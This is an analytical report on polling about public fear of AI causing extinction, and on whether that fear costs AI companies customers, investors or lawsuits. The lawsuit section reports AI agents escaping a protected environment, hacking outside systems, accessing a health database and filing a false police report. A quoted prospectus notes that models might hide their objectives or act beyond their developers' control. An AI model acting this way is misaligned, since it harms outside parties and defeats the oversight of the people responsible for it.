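These figures are consistent because a few very high answers pull up the average. Five people who answered 1, 1, 15, 40 and 73 percent would produce the same average, median and most common answer as the survey. A journalist could therefore accurately report either that the public sees a one-in-four chance of extinction or that the most common estimate is one in a hundred. The two reports would leave readers with opposite impressions.

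People may also have little sense of what small probabilities mean, or may not want to look foolish. As a check, Rethink Priorities asked its April respondents what share of other Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years. The average guess was 18 percent, twice the share who said so themselves. Some respondents may have hidden their own fear, or they may have overestimated how worried others were.

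In Jain's mid-2026 poll of registered voters, 27 percent thought extinction from AI was likely, which is within the range of these older results. In Quinnipiac's poll a few months later, 73 percent were concerned. A gap this large would be expected if many people are concerned about a danger they consider improbable.

### How AI compares with other threats

After YouGov published its first extinction poll in April 2023, critics suggested that the questionnaire had frightened people into their answers. Before asking about extinction, YouGov had asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence and whether developers should pause some of their work, and had quoted a warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov ran a redesigned poll within weeks. It moved the pause question to the end and dropped the one about intelligence. It also asked about human extinction in general before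 mentioning AI, let respondents say that AI could not possibly cause it, and listed AI alongside eight other possible causes.

In both the first poll, of 20,810 adults, and the second, of 1,000 adult citizens, 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov also randomly assigned people to one of three versions of the question about a pause, and support varied only from 57 to 61 percent. Earlier questions in a poll and small changes in phrasing therefore seem to matter less than the type of question.

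The redesigned poll also shows that people readily say they are concerned. Two-thirds of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, and the same proportion about a world war doing so. Pandemics concerned 53 percent and climate change 52 percent. AI ranked fifth of the nine threats, ahead of an act of God and an asteroid. But 25 percent were concerned about an alien invasion, and one in ten about all nine threats, so at least some of the concern about AI is probably no deeper than the concern about aliens.

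Naming a cause also raises the number. When YouGov asked people about human extinction from any cause, 43 percent were concerned, but when it later asked the same sample about extinction through nuclear war, 66 percent were. Anyone concerned about the second should also be concerned about the first. YouGov described this as an example of the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific event more believable than the general category it belongs to. A question that describes a vivid AI disaster can produce more concern than one about disaster in general.

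Concern falls sharply when people have to choose between threats. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens to pick from a list up to three dangers that were most likely to cause human extinction. Nuclear war was chosen by 55 percent, climate change by 34 percent, a pandemic by 26 percent and a meteor or asteroid by 22 percent. AI and robots were chosen by 16 percent, whereas seven weeks earlier 43 percent of a similar YouGov sample had been concerned about AI ending the human race. Only 2 percent chose an alien invasion, so the limit on choices removes much casual concern.

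Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll let respondents choose only one threat, which is how it arrived at 4 percent for AI. Nuclear war led with 42 percent, and even a pandemic got only 8 percent.

Ranking questions can understate fear of AI by as much as concern questions overstate it. A person who saw a 20 percent chance of extinction from AI and a 25 percent chance from nuclear war would be extremely frightened of AI by most standards, but would still rank nuclear war first. AI's share also depends on which other dangers the pollster lists. The 4 percent figure includes only people who ranked AI first, and many others may fear it too.

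### Asking without mentioning AI

An open question avoids suggesting any particular danger. The Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise public awareness of these risks, has repeatedly asked Americans on Prolific to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. It counts a person as aware of the risk from AI if they mention AI, robots or computers.

In December 2022, 7 percent did so. The share rose to 12 percent in April 2023, 15 percent in April 2024, 24 percent in December 2025 and 34 percent in the newest wave, from 2026. The organization attributes the latest rise partly to faster progress in AI and to media coverage of incidents with rogue AI systems over the summer.

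Each wave has only about 300 respondents. If these were random samples, the ten-point rise since December 2025 would have a margin of error of about seven points, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain it. But people who take paid surveys online may follow AI more closely than other Americans, and the mix of people on the site may have changed since 2022. The organization warns that some respondents did not take the questions seriously and says the 34 percent figure is not very meaningful on its own, so the steady rise is better evidence than the level.

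Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 people in Britain a similar open question in the summer of 2024 and weighted the responses to represent the adult population. It estimated that 9 percent of British adults would name AI, compared with 58 percent for climate change and 42 percent for nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction. When YouGov included AI in a list in 2023, about 17 percent picked it. Rethink Priorities suggested that people may find the danger plausible once someone mentions it but rarely think of it unaided, or that they may think of it but worry that writing it down would look silly.

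If the American open-question results are roughly right, Americans now think of the danger much more readily. In the newest wave, twice as many people named AI unprompted as had chosen it from YouGov's list a year earlier, which is the opposite of the British pattern. The two American samples are too different to compare exactly, but if people feared AI only because pollsters mentioned it, the number naming it unprompted would not grow.

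### The results by type of question

| Type of question | Source and date | Respondents | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern about a threat to human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | US adults, random telephone numbers | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Concern about the end of the human race | YouGov, March–April 2026 | 1,099 US adult citizens, opt-in panel | 45% very or somewhat concerned |
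| Size of the risk | Public First, September 2026, from The Express Tribune | 2,064 US adults, online | 63% at least a moderate risk |
| Likelihood within a set time | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 US adults, Prolific | 9% within 10 years and 22% within 50 years, at least moderately likely |
| Up to three choices from a list | YouGov, August 2025 | 1,128 US adult citizens, opt-in panel | 16% |
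| One choice from a list | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 US adults, Prolific | 4% |
| Three answers without a list | Existential Risk Observatory, 2026 | About 300 US adults, Prolific | 34% |
| Three answers without a list | Rethink Priorities, July–August 2024 | 1,452 British adults, Prolific | 9% |

The rows differ in wording, sample and date, so the difference between two rows does not measure a change in opinion. The most useful comparison is between the 45 percent in YouGov's concern question and the 16 percent on its list, since both polls used the same panel within about eight months. Changes over time are clearest when one pollster repeats the same question to the same kind of sample.

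### Whether concern is growing

Pew Research Center has the longest series from a probability sample, but it asks about AI in general. Respondents say whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 37 percent in November 2021 to 52 percent in the summer of 2023, and it was still 52 percent in June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults (Pew Research Center, 2026).

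Pew's 2021 question used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs" and briefly defined them, so the start of the series is not strictly comparable with the rest. The change in wording doesn't explain the increase, because Pew had adopted the present wording by December 2022, when the figure was 38 percent, and the 14-point jump came in the following eight months. OpenAI had released ChatGPT just before that period began. Most of the increase came from people who had been equally concerned and excited, a group that shrank from 46 to 36 percent.

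In YouGov's polls, by contrast, concern about extinction fell and then recovered. It dropped from 46 percent in April 2023 to 36 percent in a late 2024 survey that MarketingProfs reported. It was 37 percent in March 2025 and 43 percent that June, and by spring 2026 it had returned to about its 2023 level.

| Year | Pew: more concerned than excited | YouGov: concerned that AI will end the human race | Existential Risk Observatory: named AI unprompted |
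|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | – | – |
| 2022 | 38% | – | 7% |
| 2023 | 52% | 46% | 12% |
| 2024 | 51% | 36% | 15% |
| 2025 | 50% | 37% in March, 43% in June | 24% |
| 2026 | 52% | 45% in March–April | 34% |

Fear of extinction in YouGov's polling fell by ten points and then recovered, while general concern about AI in Pew's hardly moved. A company that watched only Pew's figure would have missed the fall and the recovery. The fall suggests that some people's concern fades when the subject gets less attention, as it did after the open letters and warnings of spring 2023.

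General opinion of AI was also steady through most of 2026. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the share of adults expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country was 42 percent in February and March and 39 percent in June and July, a difference within the margin of error. Over the same months, opposition to new data centers in people's own areas rose from 49 to 61 percent. Quinnipiac found little change between March and September in the share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, despite the alarming news shortly before the second poll.

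Opinion had shifted by Pew's next survey, of 5,273 adults on October 12–18. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reported that more Americans worried that AI was moving too fast, and more expected it to harm the environment and school education, with young adults driving the increase.

The answer options also affect the results of general questions about AI. When Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, 37 percent did so and only 9 percent were mainly excited. Quinnipiac offered no middle answer, and 34 percent expected more good than harm. Negative views still outnumber positive ones in all five of Roser's surveys, so the direction of opinion is much more certain than its strength.

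### Differences by party, age and country

Both Democrats and Republicans in the United States worry about AI, although Democrats now tend to express more concern. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI. Public First found that 70 percent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60 percent of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Equal shares of the two groups thought that outcome almost certain.

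The gap between liberals and conservatives in concern about AI causing human extinction is new. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By September 2026, concern had risen to 61 percent among liberals and was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44 percent.

The gap between Democrats and Republicans is wider when the answer is more strongly worded. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious in the Economist/YouGov poll of September 18–21. The gap between the parties was 24 points, compared with 7 points in Pew's survey.

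Democrats express more concern about AI than Republicans when asked how concerned they are, but ranking questions reverse the pattern. On YouGov's list in August 2025, 18 percent of Republicans chose AI as a likely cause of extinction, compared with 12 percent of Democrats. Respondents could choose up to three causes, and 56 percent of Democrats chose climate change, compared with 12 percent of Republicans. Republicans therefore had more choices left for other dangers. A politician who relied on the list alone would conclude that AI was mainly a Republican worry.

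Young adults are more likely than older ones to fear extinction from AI. In YouGov's redesigned 2023 poll, 60 percent of adults under 30 were concerned about it, twice the share of those 65 and over. But young adults were also more concerned about human extinction in general (62 percent versus 29 percent), so AI may have little to do with the difference.

Opt-in panels are especially unreliable for young adults. Roser cites an opt-in poll in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, while Pew found 3 percent on its randomly recruited panel. The Annenberg survey is more reliable because it used a probability sample, and it also found younger adults more negative about AI. In its summer wave, 47 percent of people aged 18 to 29 expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 30 percent of those 65 and over. However, Rethink Priorities found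 in 2025 that older adults were more likely to agree that AI poses a significant danger, so the age pattern depends on the question asked.

In a 2023 YouGov poll, 63 percent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. Age may explain part of this gap, because young people also use AI more. Among Annenberg's respondents in 2026, heavy users were the least negative group about AI's general effects. People can apparently like a product and still fear what the technology might become, so a worried public may not stop buying it.

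There is little evidence on fear of extinction from AI outside the United States. In the Existential Risk Observatory's early surveys, about 11 percent of Dutch respondents named AI unprompted, compared with 7 percent of Americans. The British figure of 9 percent in 2024 was lower than the organization's American figure of 15 percent that year, but Rethink Priorities had weighted its sample to match the population. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* suggests that general worry was also rising in Britain by September 2026. These results give no reason to think that only Americans fear extinction from AI, but they are too few to show which countries fear it most.

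### Testing whether the concern is a stable belief

The share of people concerned about AI can stay the same from one poll to the next even if many individuals change their minds. Rethink Priorities warned in 2023 that surveys on such an unfamiliar subject might collect "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up on the spot when asked.

Interviewing the same people again is the most direct way to measure how stable their answers are. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed people about their general views of AI in February and March 2026, then re-interviewed 1,241 of them about four months later. It calculated the correlation between their first and second answers. A correlation of 1 means that people kept exactly the same positions relative to one another, and 0 means that the first answer did not help predict the second. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the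 country and 0.66 for how often people used AI.

People's opinions of AI were thus about as stable as their reports of their own behavior, which is evidence that most of them weren't answering at random. But the calculation for AI's expected effect covered only 1,089 of the 1,241 people. The others had presumably said "not sure" at least once, and leaving them out would make opinion look more stable than it is. Annenberg also didn't ask about extinction, which most people have much less experience judging than AI's effects on jobs or schools.

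*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compared the answers 89 people gave about extinction before and after a talk at Harvard in March 2026 on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After the talk, their median estimate of the probability of existential risk from advanced AI was 70 percent, compared with the 15 percent Rethink Priorities estimated for American adults in 2023. People who choose to attend such a talk are not typical, and the survey could not show whether they would hold the same view months later.

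A better test would ask the same probability sample the extinction question at least three times, several months apart. Two interviews are not enough to distinguish careless answers from real changes of mind, because both lower the correlation between interviews. A third interview makes it possible to tell them apart. Suppose the correlation between successive interviews is 0.64. The correlation between the first and third should also be about 0.64 if people's beliefs are stable but they answer a little carelessly, and about 0.41 (0.64 × 0.64) if they answer accurately but their views drift at random.

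The pollster should offer "not sure" each time and ask for both a level of concern and a probability by a fixed date. It could also show a random half of the sample the best arguments on both sides before asking, to see how easily the answers change. At least one round of interviews should take place when AI is not dominating the news, to see how many people who were very concerned in a month like September 2026 still are.

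## Whether public fear costs AI companies trust, customers or capital

Even sincere, stable public fear costs AI companies money only when people act on it, for example by cancelling a subscription, refusing to invest or going to court. Most Americans say they distrust the people who run these companies, yet more Americans use ChatGPT every year. In November 2026, investors paid a record sum for shares in Anthropic, which had warned them in writing about existential risk.

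### Why a frightened voter may do nothing

Only 6 percent of the voters in Jain's survey put AI among their top two issues, although 27 percent thought it was likely to drive humanity extinct. He argues that this is because the danger stays theoretical for people who have not felt AI's effects in their own lives. Voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI.

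The gap shows that few voters would choose a candidate mainly because of AI. The rest may still care about it, since a question about the top two issues doesn't distinguish someone who ranks AI third from someone who never thinks about it. Voters who expect AI to cause extinction may also rank it low because they think the threat is decades away and rent is a more immediate concern, or because they believe that nothing can be done.

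Even a small minority could hurt a company. The United States has more than 150 million registered voters, so the roughly 2 percent who expected extinction and also ranked AI that high would be at least 3 million people, far more than most boycotts attract. But they would have to be organized, and many may not be customers.

Salience can also rise quickly. Jain compared AI to abortion, where polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular but gave little sign of how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the Supreme Court overturned it. His survey ended on June 3, 2026, before the summer's incidents with rogue AI agents and the September warnings, so the 6 percent figure may already be out of date, and a company would be taking a risk by treating it as permanent.

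### Messages about extinction

Campaigners disagree about whether talking about extinction raises the issue's salience. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that it does not, for three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of death and become defensive when they encounter them. They underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of rapidly accelerating AI feel unrealistic. They also engage more with information that relates to their own lives, and an AI takeover is outside anyone's experience.

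People in the US and elsewhere rarely searched the web for "AI extinction", even after prominent scientists issued warnings. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when news outlets reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Parents can imagine losing a child much more easily than they can imagine the end of humanity.

The film *The Day After* is hard for this theory to explain, because it changed opinion on nuclear weapons in 1983 by depicting a catastrophe that had not happened. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many had lived through the Second World War. If they are right, AI incidents that people can picture should make warnings about loss of control more effective.

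In October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages on six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time, so they saw each message about three times. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall, though adults under 25 ranked it fourth.

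This method measures only relative appeal, as does a poll that makes people choose between threats. One theme would come first and another last even if all 18 messages, or none of them, made people eager to sign a petition. Each theme had only three messages, so a single bad one could distort the result. One mental health message did so badly that it pulled down its theme's average. The researchers want to mobilize the public and were looking for the best message to use, rather than testing whether warnings about extinction have any effect.

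*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a study of a talk at Harvard, is better evidence that people will change their minds about extinction. The average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent among the 89 people surveyed both before and after the talk. Twenty-nine raised their estimates and six lowered them. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, for an average increase of 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered theirs.

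Half of this self-selected audience already put the risk at about 50 percent or higher, and the study had no comparison group. The speaker, Nate Soares, was also one of the study's two authors, and people who had just listened to him may have felt some pressure to agree. Even before the talk, 93 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but the survey didn't ask whether anyone planned to do anything about it.

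The two studies are compatible. An hour of argument may convince interested people that extinction is likely, while a one-sentence message about extinction moves the general public less than a message about jobs does. To find out whether warnings lead to action, researchers could show randomly chosen people a message about extinction, a message about jobs or no message, then count how many cancel a subscription or write to a legislator over the following months.

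### Distrust and growing use

Few Americans trust the leaders of AI companies. In September 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 45 percent had no trust in them at all, 29 percent did not have much, and only 3 percent had a lot. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27 percent trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30 to 20 percent. Gallup's question covers any business that uses AI, such as a bank or an insurer, so it is a weaker measure of trust in frontier AI companies than Quinnipiac's.

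Over the same period, chatbots became much more popular. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) has figures on both use and confidence from a February survey of 5,119 adults.

| US adults | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have used or use ChatGPT (Pew) | 18% | 23% | 34% | 44% |
| Have used or use any AI chatbot (Pew) | – | 33% | – | 49% |
| Have little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly (Pew) | – | 59% | – | 59% |
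| Trust businesses to use AI responsibly (Gallup) | – | – | 31% | 27% |

Lack of confidence in companies was the same in 2026 as in 2024, while the share of adults using chatbots grew by about half. Pew changed the wording of its questions about use in 2026, so part of the latest increase may come from the new wording. But the share of adults using ChatGPT had already almost doubled between 2023 and 2025 under the old wording.

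Younger adults again used AI more and worried about it more. Adults under 50 were twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT (57 versus 28 percent), and those under 30 were the most likely to expect AI to harm society.

A person can reasonably distrust AI companies and keep using their products. Someone who cancels a subscription loses all of its benefits but barely reduces the risk of extinction. In Pew's survey, 30 percent of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5 percent said they hurt it. Many people also use chatbots at work, where their employer may choose the product. And distrust of every AI company gives a customer no reason to switch between them.

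AI use has grown, but it might have grown faster without public fear. About half of American adults still did not use chatbots in February 2026, and fear may have kept some of them away. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a survey of 37 countries by Gallup and Microsoft, which found that frequent users generally trusted AI more and felt better about it. Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, said the direction of causation was unknown. If experience makes people comfortable with AI, companies can expect distrust to shrink as use spreads. But if distrust keeps people from using AI, companies may be losing potential customers they have no record of.

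### Customer campaigns

In early 2026, the QuitGPT campaign urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. Its organizers' main objections were political and included donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The campaign gained support when OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon at the end of February, but Pew finished its survey on February 23, so its figures cannot reflect the deal. Since existential risk was not the main complaint, even a large loss of subscribers would be weak evidence of how much fear of extinction hurts a company.

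Counts of pledges and deleted apps also overstate lost revenue, because many people use the free version and some of those who leave come back. If a million people canceled a $20 monthly subscription for good, OpenAI would lose $240 million a year. Anthropic took in about that much every two days in the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI would also lose revenue from customers who switched from ChatGPT to another company's chatbot, but their money would still fund frontier AI development.

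The same dispute with the Pentagon shows that a company can lose customers by being cautious. Anthropic had refused to give the military permission to use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a national security risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases or demand extra contract protections.

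Large buyers have more power than individual subscribers. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports that Anthropic gets much of its revenue from a few customers, including SpaceX and Microsoft, and through a few distribution channels. Losing any one of them could hurt its finances. Campaigners could target large buyers, as the Rainforest Action Network did, but SpaceX is unlikely to object to the industry's risks because it develops frontier AI itself.

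### What Anthropic told investors

Before a company first sells shares to the public, it must file a prospectus describing its business and the risks to investors. Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026, weeks after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing for slower development of the most advanced models (PBS News, *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Ortutay counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 pages of risk factors in SpaceX's prospectus. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the section at 69,800 words, more than four times as long as the one in Meta's prospectus.

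Anthropic wrote that advanced AI systems without enough safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company's models might conceal their objectives or act outside its control, and it might become less able to measure whether they were safe. The losses from a catastrophe might be more than any single insurer could cover, and perhaps more than the whole insurance industry could.

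The company also described the reputation commons almost exactly as King, Lenox and Barnett had. Even if its own models did no harm, it wrote, "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI" could damage the whole industry's reputation and provoke a public backlash and sweeping regulation. Anthropic's lawyers and executives evidently considered public anger a plausible financial risk, but they did not estimate its size or say it had already cost the company anything.

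The length of the risk list in Anthropic's IPO filing is weak evidence of how worried the company was. Jay Ritter, an expert on stock market listings quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, said that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Companies have a legal reason to do so, since investors can sue over undisclosed risks.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly. He thought Anthropic was trying to sound as normal as possible by playing down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. If he is right, the executives expected investors to dislike costly caution more than danger.

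According to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*, if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot first after the listing, analysts might call Anthropic slow and too safe, and investors might be angry even if the company had made the right decision. Investors would have limited power over the company because the founders keep a majority of the votes on most matters, but a falling share price could still make it harder to raise money or reward staff.

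### The listing and the statement against it

On November 18, the day Anthropic set the price of its shares, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. "Anthropic is not a safe AI company," they wrote. They also said it was using its reputation for safety to court investors and quietly weakening its safety pledges.

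The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, led the effort. Signatories included the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart and the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Judea Pearl. Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, counted about 430 signatories by the evening of November 19, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, reported more than 1,000 five days later. The signatories did not all share the same fear. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, noted that one was Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, a leading advocate of faster AI development.

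Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite public fear of AI. Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.34 billion by selling 980 million shares at $83 each, above the advertised range of $70 to $78. The previous record was the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on November 19, then fell to about $100. The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) reports a gain of 17 percent.

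The listing cannot show that the statement had no effect, mainly because no one can observe what the price would have been without it. Investors had also spent weeks deciding how many shares to order, and they had at most a few hours to reconsider before the company set the price. The statement contained little that they didn't already know. Each dollar off the share price would have reduced the amount raised by $980 million. If fear of AI had lowered the price from $88 to $83, the offering would have raised $4.9 billion less and would still have broken the record.

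The prospectus provides stronger evidence about investors. They had more than three weeks to read about existential risk in it, and demand still pushed the share price above the advertised range. Ruwitch (2026), in *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand*, mentioned two concerns that had not deterred investors, a possible AI bubble and volatile technology stocks, neither of which has much to do with safety.

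Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20 percent of the shares, worth about $16 billion at the offering price, for individual investors. Some buyers may well have been among the large majority of Americans who tell pollsters they are concerned about human survival.

Buying Anthropic shares is consistent with fearing extinction. Nolan reports that Amodei puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 to 25 percent. If that happened, Anthropic shares would become worthless, but so would government bonds, houses and supermarket shares, so the danger gives investors no financial reason to prefer these to Anthropic. An investor who accepts the 10 percent figure also sees a 90 percent chance that AI doesn't destroy humanity, in which case Anthropic might be extremely valuable.

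Financial markets can penalize a company for being accident-prone even though they ignore extinction. If an AI system caused an accident that killed a thousand people, Anthropic's shares could collapse while the supermarket's barely moved, so investors should demand a higher return to compensate for that risk. Some people may also refuse to own the shares for moral reasons. Unless they are very numerous, other investors can buy the shares instead, just as new customers often replaced lost ones in Wang's study of stores.

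### Lawsuits over loss of control

People who fear AI can also sue, which takes only a few determined plaintiffs. On November 12, 2026, a week before the listing, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in a California state court. Their central claim, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026), is that the companies are knowingly building technology that poses catastrophic risks to humanity.

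The case relies on actual incidents. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), hundreds of AI agents escaped from a supposedly protected environment at OpenAI in July and hacked another company's online platform, and OpenAI did not find out until days later. The plaintiffs also list cases where AI agents gained access to an Australian government health database, tried to hack a university's digital library and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Companies were reportedly investigating thousands of such events.

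The nonprofits are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. They want an injunction, a court order requiring the companies to change their practices. The law does not let private plaintiffs collect damages, so the companies do not face a large payout, but an order restricting how they build or run their models could cost them far more than their legal fees.

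As private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law, the nonprofits must show that the conduct caused them to lose money or property, which is difficult when the main harm is a future danger to everyone. An advocacy group may be able to meet this requirement by showing that it had to divert staff time and money to counter the conduct. The nonprofits must also persuade a judge that a court should supervise such a technical industry, and they must propose an order precise enough to enforce.

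The lawsuit shows that organized groups will act on fear of losing control of AI, but it had not visibly harmed the companies by the time Anthropic listed. Investors had a week to consider it before they bought. They may have expected the plaintiffs to lose or the case to take years, or reasoned that an order against all five companies would not put Anthropic at a disadvantage.

### What would show a real cost

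An accident can leave an AI company with fewer subscribers than it would otherwise have had, even if its total keeps growing. Suppose a company has 10 million subscribers when its model causes a serious accident, and 10.1 million three months later. If similar companies grew by 6 percent over the same three months, it would probably have had 10.6 million without the accident, or about half a million more. Researchers would need monthly figures for several companies to measure this difference, and AI companies rarely publish them.

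The third quarter of 2026 offers a rough test of how customers react to a safety failure. OpenAI's agents escaped in July, so a strong customer reaction should have helped its competitors. Yet Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI that quarter. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 percent to $16.8 billion, which he considered disappointing after its earlier growth, and its valuation on prediction markets fell by about 4 percent on the news. He blamed unpopular models, stronger competition and possibly a seasonal dip, not concern about safety.

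This evidence counts against a large penalty for OpenAI, but it does not rule out a small one. OpenAI might have grown faster without the escape. By the autumn, reports of other incidents had also started to appear, including some involving Anthropic's models, so customers had no obviously safe company to choose. If people blamed the whole industry, a comparison between two AI companies would not show the damage.

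A penalty from investors would appear in a company's cost of capital, the return it must offer the people who finance it. If lenders charged a company half a percentage point more than similar companies after a safety scandal, it would pay an extra $250 million a year on $50 billion of debt. After two years, the extra interest would total $500 million, more than the $450 million that a three-month delay cost the fictional company Cedar. Shareholders could impose the same kind of penalty by paying less for new shares. Researchers would have to separate the effect of safety concerns from the effects of falling technology stocks, disappointing revenue and worries about an AI bubble.

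An accident at only one company would provide the clearest test. Researchers could compare its subscribers, large contracts and borrowing costs with those of its rivals, and check whether any gap lasted longer than the six weeks it usually took shoppers to return in Wang's study. They could also see what brought customers and lenders back. If an apology was enough, other boards would learn to apologize, but if customers and lenders returned only after the company gave an outsider the power to stop a launch, other boards would have a financial reason to do the same before an accident of their own.

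## Whether public opinion reaches companies through elections and law

A law can impose costs on every AI company at once, even if no customers leave and no investors sell. Laws are therefore the usual answer to the reputation commons problem, in which a careful company pays for safety that mostly benefits its rivals. They also require less public engagement, since legislators may act for voters who rarely think about AI if they expect those voters to approve, or to blame them after an accident if they had done nothing.

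### What people want from government

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 86 percent of adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it. Ninety-one percent thought it very or somewhat important for the United States to set guardrails for AI systems.

The pollsters also asked how fast American AI companies should go, offering four options. Thirty percent of adults wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. The remaining 23 percent chose one of the other two options or gave no opinion. Nearly three times as many adults supported independent standards as supported a halt.

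Other pollsters found similar majorities when they asked different questions. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026. Sixty-five percent said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, 26 percent "about the right amount" and 8 percent "too much". Seventy-seven percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans said "too little", as did 43 percent of the small group who expected AI's effect on the country to be very positive.

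Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story on an October AP-NORC poll, reports that 27 percent thought the pace was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said it was too fast.

People who want stricter rules may still not know whom to vote for. Few respondents in the AP-NORC poll thought either party had an advantage on AI. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better or worse than Donald Trump in eight policy areas, and AI regulation drew the largest share of "about the same" answers, at 24 percent. If voters see little difference between the parties, neither party loses much by doing nothing. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at Annenberg, thought either party could gain by persuading the public that it had the right approach.

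### Whether support survives a stated cost

Quinnipiac's question mentioned slower AI development as a drawback, but many respondents may not have seen it as one. Someone who already thinks AI is developing too fast would count it as a benefit. A stricter test would involve giving up something respondents want.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to such a test. In December 2025, they showed people in seven countries pairs of invented regulatory proposals and asked which they preferred. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or technology companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. Varying these features let the researchers estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

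The 14,239 respondents chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, or about 56 percent of the time against 44 percent. These averages can include pairs in which both proposals had the same aim, so the aim could not affect the choice. If half the pairs were like that, respondents chose safety in about 62 percent of the pairs that offered both aims, which is a clear majority but much smaller than 86 percent.

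The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and it was not statistically significant in China. Americans also preferred government authority to self-regulation. Across all seven countries, however, who should be in charge had only about a quarter as much effect as the choice between safety and innovation. Many people might therefore accept strict self-regulation if they believed it worked.

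Respondents with high incomes, advanced education and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety less strongly than everyone else did. Most legislators and company directors belong to this group, so they may underestimate how much other people want caution.

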